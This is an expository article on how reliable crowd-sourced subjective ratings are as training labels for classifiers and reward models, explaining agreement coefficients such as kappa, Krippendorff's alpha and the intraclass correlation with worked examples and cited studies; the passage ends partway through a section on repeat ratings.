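# The reliability of crowd-sourced subjective ratings used to train classifiers

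## What a crowd rating contains and what reliability means

Many computer programs, called classifiers, sort text, images and sound by qualities that no instrument can detect, such as how toxic a comment is, what emotion a face shows, or how helpful a chatbot's answer is. To build one, developers pay large numbers of people, mostly through online platforms, to judge examples, and then train the program to predict those judgements. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, are built in much the same way.

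A classifier's output, such as a toxicity score of 0.83, looks like a reading from an instrument. Whether it behaves like one depends on whether the people who rated the training examples, or other raters, would give the same answers again, and whether those answers concern toxicity at all. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that collecting ratings is measurement, but that developers seldom treat it that way. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers, and found that agreement between raters serves as the main test of quality. Agreement is relevant to whether the answers would be repeated, but hardly at all to whether they concern toxicity.

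### From a comment to a score

The process of turning judgements into scores is unusually well documented for toxicity because of Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

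Suppose a reader of a news site replies to another reader, "That's a stupid argument, but go on." Comments like this make up Civil Comments, a public collection of about 1.8 million items that Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) described in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. A crowd worker reads the comment and rates it as very toxic, toxic, hard to say, or not toxic. As Yue and Vance (2026) note in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the worker sees only the comment, not the remark it answers, which might show that the two readers enjoy arguing with each other. About two thirds of the comments they studied have four raters, and some have many more.

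*TIDE* (2023) describes how the Perspective process then converts the answers to numbers. It discards the unsure answers, counts toxic and very toxic as 1 and not toxic as 0, and averages the results to get the crowd mean. Researchers often reduce this further to a yes or no, as *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) did by taking the majority view. Small choices in these steps can change the label. Suppose four raters answer toxic, hard to say, hard to say and not toxic. Without the unsure answers, the crowd mean is 0.5, so the comment is labeled toxic if half is enough. If the unsure answers stay in the count, only one rater in four called the comment toxic, and it is labeled not toxic.

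The last step is training the classifier. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) trained classifiers to detect personal attacks on Wikipedia, using about 116,000 comments with at least ten raters each. If seven of ten raters saw an attack, the comment could be labelled either "attack", the majority verdict, or 0.7, the share of raters who saw one. A classifier trained on majority verdicts estimates the probability that most raters would see an attack, while one trained on shares predicts the fraction who would. In a small neural network that read sequences of characters, training on shares instead of majority verdicts raised the rank correlation between the scores and the actual share of raters from 0.59 to 0.68. It also made the network slightly better at predicting the majority verdict.

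Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, so according to Hartmann and colleagues, a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine raters in ten would object. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only 50% of participants agreed about content that Perspective had rated 90% likely to be toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without assigning version numbers. When researchers rescored the same standard set of prompts, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic.

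### Reliability and validity

Toxicity is a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that the ratings are meant to capture. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement under stated conditions. The conditions need stating because reliability can differ depending on whether a survey is repeated with the same raters, with new raters, or in another country. Validity is whether the scores capture the intended construct.

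Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* illustrates the difference between reliability and validity with a bathroom scale. Someone who used the scale to measure height could get very consistent readings, but averaging more of them would only give a more precise estimate of weight.

Raters can all make the same mistake. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues report that under the scheme Perspective's raters used, either condition was enough. "That's a stupid argument, but go on" is rude, but it invites the other person to stay. Ten raters who follow the scheme exactly will probably all mark it toxic, in which case they agree perfectly but are all wrong by the published definition.

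Choosing the question that raters agree on most does not ensure that they are judging what it is meant to measure. Wulczyn and colleagues tried several wordings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one with the most agreement. This is a sensible way to find a clear question, but it would also favour one that everybody answers by looking for swear words.

Something close to this has happened in practice. In a case from Unofficial Google Data Science, two groups of generalists judged whether advertisements broke a policy. The group with the old labelling tools agreed among themselves more than the experts did, yet their pooled verdicts lay further from the experts' than those of a less consistent group with new tools. A language model can serve as a rater too, and there the gap can be starker. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku 5.5 label some 60,000 comments a second time, and only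 2.4% of its verdicts changed. But among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku is a very repeatable judge of something that is partly grammar. (The yardstick here is the crowd's own majority, which may have shared errors of its own.)

### The parts of a rating

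Psychologists have long written a score as a true part plus an error, $X = T + E$. In this model, classical test theory, reliability is the true part's share of the variance:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

The term "true score" can mislead, because it means the average rating an item would get from an unlimited number of raters, whatever those raters are responding to. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish an item's true label from error that belongs to the item itself, such as an ambiguity that misleads careful readers. When that error shifts all raters in the same direction, the ratings contain only the sum of the label and the error. Both are then part of $T$ and count as signal, so ten raters can be reliable and still wrong. Separating the label from the error requires evidence from outside the ratings.

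The error part needs splitting as well. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, replaces the single error with one term for each source of variation, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains for tests of people. For crowd ratings the thing under measurement is the item, so the rating of item $i$ by rater $r$ on occasion $t$ becomes

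$$X_{irt} = \mu + a_i - s_r + v_{ir} + e_{irt}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. Take the "stupid argument" comment again. This crowd finds it somewhat ruder than the average comment, and that is the item part, $a_i$. One rater hardly ever calls anything toxic; this is severity, $s_r$, with a minus sign because a severe rater needs more before giving a high rating. The same rater happens to detest the word "stupid" and so marks this comment higher than their usual restraint would predict. That stable departure is the personal view, $v_{ir}$. And today the rater is tired and clicks one box too far, which is occasion noise, $e_{irt}$. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up to the variance of the ratings.

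Most datasets cannot separate a rater's personal view of an item from a careless mistake. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a model with a term for the dialogue, a term for the rater and a residual, which includes both considered disagreement and accidental clicks. Only a second rating by the same person can separate them. It is also not obvious that personal view should count as error. It should if toxicity is a single fact about a comment, but if toxicity depends partly on the reader, personal view is part of what we might want a classifier to learn. Chew and colleagues build a version of their model for each case.

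Country, social group and question wording each add two kinds of term. For example, people in one country may rate everything higher, which shifts $\mu$, or may find particular comments worse than people elsewhere do, which changes $a_i$. Researchers cannot detect either effect in a study with one crowd and one questionnaire, because country, social group and wording do not vary within it.

All these calculations assume that answers are numbers on an evenly spaced scale. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) coded very toxic as −2, toxic as −1, unsure as 0 and not toxic as 1. This makes the step from toxic to very toxic as large as the step from unsure to not toxic, and it treats "unsure" as a mild degree of toxicity. The rule in *TIDE* avoids this but discards the difference between toxic and very toxic. Experiments with different rating scales, described later, test the assumption of even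 spacing.

### A worked example

The table lists an invented variance for each part of a rating and the kind of study that isolates that part. Tests of trained classifiers come after these studies because a classifier learns whatever mixture of these parts its labels contain.

| Part of the rating | Variance | Study that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 1.0 | Several raters judge the same items on one occasion |
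| Severity | 0.5 | A statistical model compares raters across many items |
| Personal view | 0.8 | Repeat ratings, set beside other people's ratings |
| Occasion noise | 0.7 | The same rater judges the same items again |
| Country or social group | not in the example | Different populations judge the same items |
| Question wording or scale | not in the example | Raters judge the same items on a different form |
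| Error common to all raters | inside the item part | Comparison with experts, outcomes or the definition |

The variances sum to 3.0. Let two raters, drawn afresh for every item, give one rating each. Their ratings have only the item part in common, so across items they correlate

$$\frac{1.0}{1.0+0.5+0.8+0.7} = 0.33$$

Now let one person rate all the items twice. The two passes share the item part and that person's views. Severity drops out, because it is the same for every item and a correlation ignores constants:

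$$\frac{1.0+0.8}{1.0+0.8+0.7} = 0.72$$

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first includes variance from severity and the second does not. Without that variance, the ratings of two fixed people who both rate every item would correlate at $1.0/2.5 = 0.40$. The difference between 0.40 and 0.72 is the share of variance due to personal view, 0.8 out of 2.5. In this crowd, carelessness and other passing causes account for 0.7 of the 2.0 units of variance that do not come from the item, and stable differences between people account for the rest. A developer who knew only the 0.33 might blame it mainly on careless workers.

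A correlation near 0.33 is realistic for this subject. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) puts agreement coefficients, which roughly resemble this correlation, at 0.2 to 0.4 for judgements of toxicity in online discussions. Wulczyn and colleagues found 0.45 for personal attacks. Agreement figures do not show how the remainder divides.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) estimates several of these parts. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well the emojis chosen by eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. Every rater judged every combination of model and sentence. Differences in the raters' overall averages accounted for 29.1% of the random variation (one averaged 4.35, another 2.86), and their differences over particular sentences accounted for 22.9%. The sentence itself accounted for 7.3%. A residual 32.6%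 combines noise with raters' opinions about single outputs, which can't be separated because nobody rated the same output twice. Three raters are too few to estimate the 29.1% figure with any precision, but the results suggest that raters are not interchangeable.

### What averaging buys

Developers deal with disagreement by averaging. The item part is the same in every rating of an item, so the mean of $k$ ratings keeps it whole. The other parts, with fresh raters each time, are independent from one rating to the next, and averaging divides their variance by $k$. The reliability of the mean is therefore

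$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/k}$$

Multiply top and bottom by $k$ and divide both by the total variance of a single rating. Since $\sigma_T^2/\sigma_X^2 = \rho$ and $\sigma_E^2/\sigma_X^2 = 1-\rho$, this becomes

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. In the example, $\rho$ is one third. Five raters give a reliability of $\frac{5/3}{1+4/3} = 0.71$ and ten give $\frac{10/3}{1+3} = 0.83$, so the second five add much less than the first five.

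If the Civil Comments coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 are treated as single-rating reliabilities, the formula gives a reliability between 0.50 and 0.73 for the mean of four raters, the usual number in that dataset. Converting that mean to a yes-or-no label generally lowers reliability further.

The formula also assumes that you add more of whatever is making the ratings unreliable. When Sadab and Sakhawat had raters compare eight language models, the raters' disagreements about the models were larger than the differences between the models, and the ranking had a reliability of 0.34. They estimated that reaching 0.8 with the same 290 sentences would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough, because adding sentences doesn't average out three people's preferences among the models.

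### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

Unreliable scores also correlate less with everything else. Random error adds to the variance of each measure and nothing to their covariance, so the observed correlation $r_{xy}$ comes out smaller than the correlation between the true scores. Spearman's correction for attenuation, from 1904, undoes the shrinkage:

$$\rho_{xy} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}}$$

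Here $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose the means of five raters, with reliability 0.71, correlate 0.50 with expert scores of reliability 0.80. The corrected correlation is $0.50/\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.80} = 0.66$. By the same reasoning, a single rating in this example correlates $\sqrt{0.33} = 0.58$ with the mean of an infinite number of raters.

The choice of reliability under the square root determines what counts as error. Suppose one rater's scores for all the items correlate 0.30 with an outcome that researchers can measure exactly. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.72}$ removes only occasion noise and gives 0.35, the correlation for that rater's settled judgement. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.40}$ also treats the rater's personal view as error and gives 0.47. Both corrections are legitimate, but for different questions, so a paper that reports a corrected figure without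 naming the reliability used omits important information.

The correction also assumes, as Wong and colleagues state, that the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. This assumption fails if crowd workers and experts both overreact to swearing. The shared error raises the observed correlation, and the correction then raises it further.

### A repeatable mean without a shared view

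By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging enough raters brings the reliability of the mean rating as close to 1 as desired, provided single ratings have a reliability above zero. If single ratings from different raters correlate at only 0.10, the mean of 36 ratings per item has a reliability of 0.80. Averaging reduces the effect of personal views on the mean, but the variance of those views among raters stays at 0.8.

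Suppose half of a large crowd always calls a certain comment toxic and the other half never does. The mean rating from 100 randomly chosen raters will be 0.5, give or take about 0.05, and another random sample of 100 will give much the same result. The mean is highly repeatable even though it matches no rater's opinion. A classifier that learns to output 0.5 for this comment has learned how the crowd divides. A second comment could have the same mean because each rater's own judgment varies from day to day, and the mean alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

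A reliability coefficient also applies only to the crowd that produced the ratings. Suppose that, of the item variance of 1.0, people everywhere share 0.7, while 0.3 reflects how one country reads particular comments. All raters from that country share the 0.3, so hiring more of them does not average it out. Ten raters per item still give a reliability of 0.83 within that country. If a second country has the same variances but its own way of reading the comments, the two sets of ten-rater means correlate at $0.7/1.2 = 0.58$. Spearman's correction raises that to 0.70, and recruiting more raters in either country does not change the corrected value.

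## Agreement between raters on one occasion

Most evidence about the reliability of crowd ratings comes from studies in which several people judge the same items once and researchers compare their answers. Counting matches is not enough, because two raters who call nearly every comment non-toxic will agree on most of them even if neither reads the comments. Researchers therefore use coefficients that compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, or compare the differences between items with the spread of ratings within each item. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) compares fourteen agreement measures and advises researchers to choose by the type of data, the number of raters and any gaps in the ratings. Three of these measures, kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation, make up most of the figures reported in studies of subjective ratings.

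### Cohen's kappa and the base-rate problem

Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two raters who sort the same items into categories:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and $P_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) has an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, judge ten items. Meg answers yes to two and Owen to four, and they give the same answer on six. By chance they would both say yes on $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$ of the items and both say no on $0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$, so $P_e$ is 0.56. Their observed agreement of 0.60 is barely above that, and kappa is only $0.04/0.44 = 0.09$.

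Kappa assumes that the raters work independently and treats every disagreement as equally bad. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, extends kappa to more than two raters, provided every item has the same number of ratings.

The correction for chance makes kappa depend heavily on how common each category is. Suppose two raters judge 100 comments and agree on 90. Of the ten they disagree on, each rater calls five toxic.

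| | Toxic comments are rare | Toxic comments are half |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say toxic | 5 | 45 |
| Both raters say not toxic | 85 | 45 |
| Only one rater says toxic | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

This result, which many statisticians call the kappa paradox, follows from the definition of reliability as a share of variance. If toxic is coded as 1 and not toxic as 0, the total variance of the ratings is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of toxic ratings. That is 0.09 in the left-hand collection and 0.25 in the right-hand one. In both collections the raters differ on 10% of comments, and the variance within comments is half of that, 0.05. Reliability is therefore $1 - 0.05/0.09 = 0.44$ in the left-hand collection and $1 - 0.05/0.25 = 0.80$ in the right-hand one, the same figures as before. The raters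 are equally erratic in both, but nearly all the comments in the left-hand collection are harmless, so there are fewer real differences between comments to detect.

Real data follow the same pattern. In *SPOT* (2025), on critical interventions in French online conversations, three raters agreed on 90.7% of their judgements of 500 comments, while chance-corrected agreement was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.86). *A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025) found particularly high raw agreement for fear, positive surprise and negative surprise, the emotions with the lowest kappas. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) attributes its very low agreement on casteism in songs to the scarcity of casteist verses in the sample.

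James mentions Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that is more stable when categories are unbalanced. It estimates chance agreement differently, as $2p(1-p)$ for two categories. In the table, the collection with few toxic comments now scores higher, at 0.88 against 0.80 for the balanced one. Whether AC1 is an improvement depends on the purpose. When one rater calls a comment toxic, the other agrees only half the time in the collection with few toxic comments, against 90% of the time in the balanced one. For a developer who wants a classifier to find toxic comments, 0.44 is therefore more informative than 0.88.

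### Krippendorff's alpha

Crowd data rarely fit the design that kappa requires, because each worker judges a handful of items and hardly any two workers judge the same set. Alpha allows any number of raters and missing ratings. Its formula works with disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole collection, whatever items they belong to. The researcher chooses the distance to suit the scale. For two answers $c$ and $k$, with $n_g$ the number of times raters used category $g$, the squared distances are:

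$$\delta^2_{\text{nominal}} = \begin{cases}0 & c = k\\ 1 & c \neq k\end{cases} \qquad \delta^2_{\text{interval}} = (c-k)^2$$

$$\delta^2_{\text{ordinal}} = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

The nominal distance suits unordered categories, and the interval distance assumes equal steps. The ordinal distance spaces categories according to how often raters used each one. If 80 ratings are "not toxic", 15 are "toxic" and 5 are "very toxic", the squared distance from "not toxic" to "toxic" is $47.5^2$, or about 2,256, while the squared distance from "toxic" to "very toxic" is $10^2 = 100$. Disagreement about whether a comment is toxic then counts more than twenty times as much as disagreement about how toxic it is.

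Krippendorff applies the three distances to one small dataset, in which four observers sort twelve units into five categories, with some ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. It rises because three quarters of the disagreements are between neighbouring categories, and the ordinal and interval distances give these less weight. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper names the distance.

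Alpha also treats raters as interchangeable. It calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled answers, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own frequencies. With two raters, unordered categories and no missing ratings, the two are only roughly equal, although James describes them as mathematically equivalent. For Meg and Owen, alpha is 0.095 and kappa is 0.091. In larger samples, alpha falls below kappa when one rater is much more severe than the other, because alpha counts a difference in severity as disagreement.

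### The intraclass correlation

For numerical ratings researchers usually report an intraclass correlation, the variance between items divided by the total variance. It comes in several forms. In the notation of the first section, with $\sigma^2_a$ for items, $\sigma^2_s$ for severity, $\sigma^2_v$ for personal views and $\sigma^2_e$ for occasion noise, the agreement form for a single rater is

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_v + \sigma^2_e}$$

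The consistency form leaves out $\sigma^2_s$ because a rater who is one point stricter throughout still ranks the items in the same order. In the first section's invented example, reliability is 0.33 in the absolute-agreement form and 0.40 in the consistency form. The Spearman–Brown formula converts either value to the reliability of the mean of $k$ raters. With five raters, the values rise to 0.71 and 0.77.

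The one-way form is for studies in which a different set of raters judges each item. Researchers cannot separate rater severity from noise in these studies, so they estimate both as one residual.

Different forms of the intraclass correlation can give very different values for the same ratings. In an example from Shrout and Fleiss (1979), *Intraclass Correlations*, four judges each rated the same six targets. For a single judge, the one-way form gave 0.17, agreement 0.29 and consistency 0.71. For the mean of the four judges, the values were 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91. The judges differed greatly in severity. This did not affect the comparison between targets, because the same four judges rated every target, but the one-way formula counts such differences as noise and so gave the lowest values. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing all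 three single-rater forms. If they are nearly equal, the raters have no systematic differences in level. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, such differences exist and the one-way value is misleading.

### A test case: conversational recommenders

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* shows a large gap between two of these models. Conversational recommenders are programs that suggest films or products during a chat. Developers often evaluate them by paying outsiders to read transcripts and judge how the user must have felt. The study tested that practice on 200 transcripts from ReDial, a public collection in which one person recommends films to another, so the "system" was human.

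The researchers recruited 124 native English speakers through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant read nine randomly chosen dialogues and one deliberately bad one. They rated 18 qualities, from accuracy to rapport, on a five-point scale from the standpoint of the person seeking a film. Seven people failed the quality checks, which left 1,053 sets of ratings, four to eight per dialogue.

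Under the one-way model, the reliability of a single rating was 0.22 for transparency and 0.00 for the other 17 qualities. The researchers then fitted a crossed model, which has separate terms for raters and dialogues. Under this model, single-rating reliability ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, and the reliability of the mean rating from about five raters ranged from 0.41 to 0.69.

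The paper attributes the difference to how strictly each worker rates. Each worker saw only nine of the 200 dialogues, so different dialogues had different raters, and a dialogue with strict raters would look worse than it was. The one-way model treats this effect as noise, while the crossed model estimates each worker's general level from their nine dialogues and adjusts for it when comparing dialogues.

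Differences in rater severity can't be the whole explanation. The study's formula for the crossed model keeps severity in the denominator, so with randomly assigned raters the two models estimate the same quantity and should give similar answers. Severity does lower the one-way figure when the same raters judge everything, as in Shrout and Fleiss's example. But even then, with five raters per item, the figure reaches zero only if severity variance is at least five times the item variance. For accuracy, items account for 0.30 of the total variance, so severity variance would have to exceed the total, which is impossible. Krippendorff's ordinal alpha, which ignores who gave which rating, was between 0.14 and 0.28 on the same data. Sampling error is also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers had calculated that their design would probably detect a reliability as low as 0.06.

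A numerical failure in fitting the one-way model would produce zeros on 17 qualities and an exact match on the eighteenth, but the published figures are not enough to confirm that this happened. Alpha supports the estimates of 0.12 to 0.30, which are low but not zero, so those are the ones to use.

The study also tested whether raters distinguished between the 18 qualities. It averaged the ratings of each dialogue and grouped the qualities whose averages were closely correlated. Thirteen of the 18 fell into three groups. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to purchase formed one, and accuracy, usefulness and ease of use belonged to another. The three groups were also closely related to each other. The authors call this a halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression of a dialogue and answer most questions from it. Only humanness, rapport, interaction adequacy, novelty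 and explainability were separate from these groups.

Unreliability may account for some of that separateness. The mean ratings of humanness have a reliability of 0.41 and those of satisfaction 0.69, so even if both measured exactly the same thing, with unrelated errors, they would correlate at only $\sqrt{0.41 \times 0.69} = 0.53$. But the errors are probably related, because each person answered all 18 questions about a dialogue in one sitting, and their mood would affect every answer. Related errors raise the correlations and make the halo look stronger. Correlating one group's accuracy ratings with another group's satisfaction ratings would remove that influence. If the halo is real, fairly high agreement on "trust" may largely be agreement about whether the conversation went well.

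### Where the verbal bands came from

The recommender study follows a convention that calls reliabilities from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate. For kappa and alpha, most papers use different labels, from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Its example was two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted the same patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 43% of 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of 69 New Orleans patients, which gives kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

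Landis and Koch called kappa values below zero poor, those up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example in their paper. Wong and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.6 nevertheless became a typical requirement for publication.

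The same kappa value can be described differently depending on the scale used. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* reports a kappa of 0.65 for toxicity and calls it substantial. On the scale used in the recommender study, it would be moderate, and it would fall just short of Krippendorff's minimum of about 0.67 for even tentative conclusions.

A more serious difficulty is that a coefficient depends on both the items and the raters. The base-rate example shows the effect of the items, but the raters can matter just as much. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Under the same guidelines, alpha ranged from 0.218 in the weakest batch, which would count as fair agreement, to 0.753 in the strongest, which would count as substantial. The paper traces this variation to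 which annotators had worked together, not to the topics.

Anyone who sets a cut-off also needs to specify whether it applies to single ratings or to averages. Liu, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRama3D*, had 13 people view each virtual-reality scene and rate how it made them feel. For a single rater, the intraclass correlation was 0.365 for pleasantness, 0.172 for the sense of control and 0.117 for arousal. For the mean of 13 raters, it was 0.882, 0.730 and 0.632, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. A threshold of 0.6 would exclude this dataset if applied to single ratings, but the averages, which the models are trained to predict, all pass. Wong and colleagues propose dropping absolute thresholds and instead comparing a dataset with a replication by other raters, an approach discussed in a later section.

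### Typical values

In 2021 Wong and colleagues compiled agreement coefficients for three kinds of judgement, using work from 2017 to 2019. The coefficients ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 for toxicity and from 0.3 to 0.5 for user satisfaction and preference. For emotions in faces, more than 80% were below 0.6. These figures are now out of date, and the newer values differ from them most for toxicity.

Recent toxicity figures are higher, but the raters have also changed. The annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) went through three rounds of training, and the Punjabi figure comes from four annotators working on a shared set of 158 song segments. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which is closer to ordinary crowd work, recruited German speakers through Prolific to label hate speech on TikTok and kept six of eight after a qualification test. They agreed less than the annotators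 in either of the other projects, and disagreed more about whether an item was hostile than about whether it referred to the group in question.

Raters find it harder to agree on emotion. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) examined the labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. They found alphas below 0.3 for all eight emotions, and warn that very different behaviour can produce the same low figure. One assistant named an emotion in only 184 passages, while the others did so in 1,593 and 1,369, so part of the apparent disagreement was missing work. In other cases, two assistants picked neighbouring emotions, both of which the passage could support, or agreed that an emotion was present but differed over its strength.

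Rarity alone does not explain the low figures for emotion. In the virtual-reality study, people chose anger in 3.4% of responses and "no obvious feeling" in 14.4%, but the alphas for the two were almost identical, at 0.077 and 0.075. Agreement was also low in *Chehre* (2026), where about 30 students judged each video of a facial expression. It was higher in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), where five listeners classified each of 6,902 recordings in which speakers tried to convey a particular emotion.

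Agreement is mixed when raters compare two texts instead of scoring them on a scale, even though nobody has to decide what a 4 means. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people chose the better of two chatbot answers or declared a tie. In 63% of the pairs they judged differently, one rater declared a tie and the other picked a side. When two raters both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. The overall alpha was 0.47, but the researchers had first removed the one annotator of six who agreed least with the others, which tends to raise agreement whether that person was careless or had a considered view. Agreement was lower in *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), which asked which of two stories was more like a third and kept only difficult cases, and in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. In the persuasion task, two people gave the same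 answer 56% of the time, while random answers would match 50% of the time.

| Judgement | Raters | Coefficient | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of text | Trained annotators | α 0.56 | *Something Just Like TRuST* |
| Toxicity of Punjabi songs | Four annotators | Fleiss's κ 0.65 | *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* |
| Hate speech on TikTok | Six Prolific workers | α 0.49 in the pilot, 0.43 in the main round | *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* |
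| Emotion felt in virtual scenes | 13 per scene | α 0.08 to 0.27, by emotion | Liu and colleagues |
| Emotion in a novel | Three research assistants | α 0.09 to 0.28, by emotion | Öhman and colleagues |
| Emotion in facial videos | About 30 students per video | α 0.31 | *Chehre* |
| Emotion in speech | Five listeners per clip | α 0.48 | *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* |
| Better chatbot answer | Five annotators | α 0.47 | *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* |
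| More similar story | Experienced annotators on the platform Toloka | α 0.33 | *SemEval-2026 Task 4* |
| More persuasive argument | Participants who passed attention checks | α 0.12 | *STATe-of-Thoughts* |

The rows can't be used to rank the tasks by agreement, because they differ in base rates, answer formats and rater training. Each of these can change a coefficient by as much as the gaps between the rows.

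### What a single occasion leaves open

High agreement can come from the choice of raters. Suppose that, in the same invented example, half of the 0.8 for personal views is common to people of the same background, and a developer recruits from one background only. That 0.4 now counts as part of the item. The reliability of a single rating rises from $1.0/3.0 = 0.33$ to $1.4/3.0 = 0.47$, although nobody is rating more carefully. James makes the same point about experts, whose similar outlook may produce high agreement and reinforce a shared bias. Similar raters can still disagree. The students in *Chehre* attended one university and had a mean age of 20, but their alpha was only 0.31.

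Low agreement is ambiguous for a different reason. When each person rates an item only once, their personal views can't be separated from noise specific to that occasion. In the virtual-reality study, 75.6% of the variance in arousal ratings was not explained by differences between scenes or by how high each person's ratings were overall, and adding more raters would not show how much of that variance was stable.

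In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had two raters rescore 250 texts after four months. Most of these texts had caused sharp disagreement the first time. In the new round, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but at only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier scores.

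## Repeat ratings by the same people

People's severity and personal views carry over from one rating to the next, so they should agree with themselves at least as well as they agree with each other. The two Estonian raters did not, and the most likely reason is the choice of texts. Where two people disagreed sharply in the first round, at least one of them had probably given a score that didn't reflect their usual opinion, and would tend to give a different one the second time. The two raters may also have come to interpret the scale more similarly in the four months between rounds.

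With items chosen in other ways, a retest measures occasion noise directly. In the difference between one person's two ratings of an item, every other part of the first section's model cancels:

$$X_{ir1} - X_{ir2} = e_{ir1} - e_{ir2}$$

The average squared difference between one person's two ratings of the same item is therefore $2\sigma^2_e$. For two different people rating the same item, it is $2(\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_v + \sigma^2_e)$. The first divided by the second is the share of disagreement between people that comes from occasion noise, which is 35% in the invented example. With yes-or-no ratings coded as 1 and 0, the squared difference is 1 when two answers differ and 0 when they match, so the average is the rate of disagreement.

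### How long to wait

A rater who remembers an earlier answer can repeat it without judging the item again, which makes occasion noise look smaller than it is. If researchers wait long enough for memory to fade, some raters will have changed their minds, and that change will look like noise.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of language-processing research in September 2022 for papers that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They found only 56 among more than 80,000. More than half were about machine translation, and just one was about abusive language. Fifteen gave too little information to work out the time between ratings. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, when raters best remember their first answers, though a few waited as long as a year.

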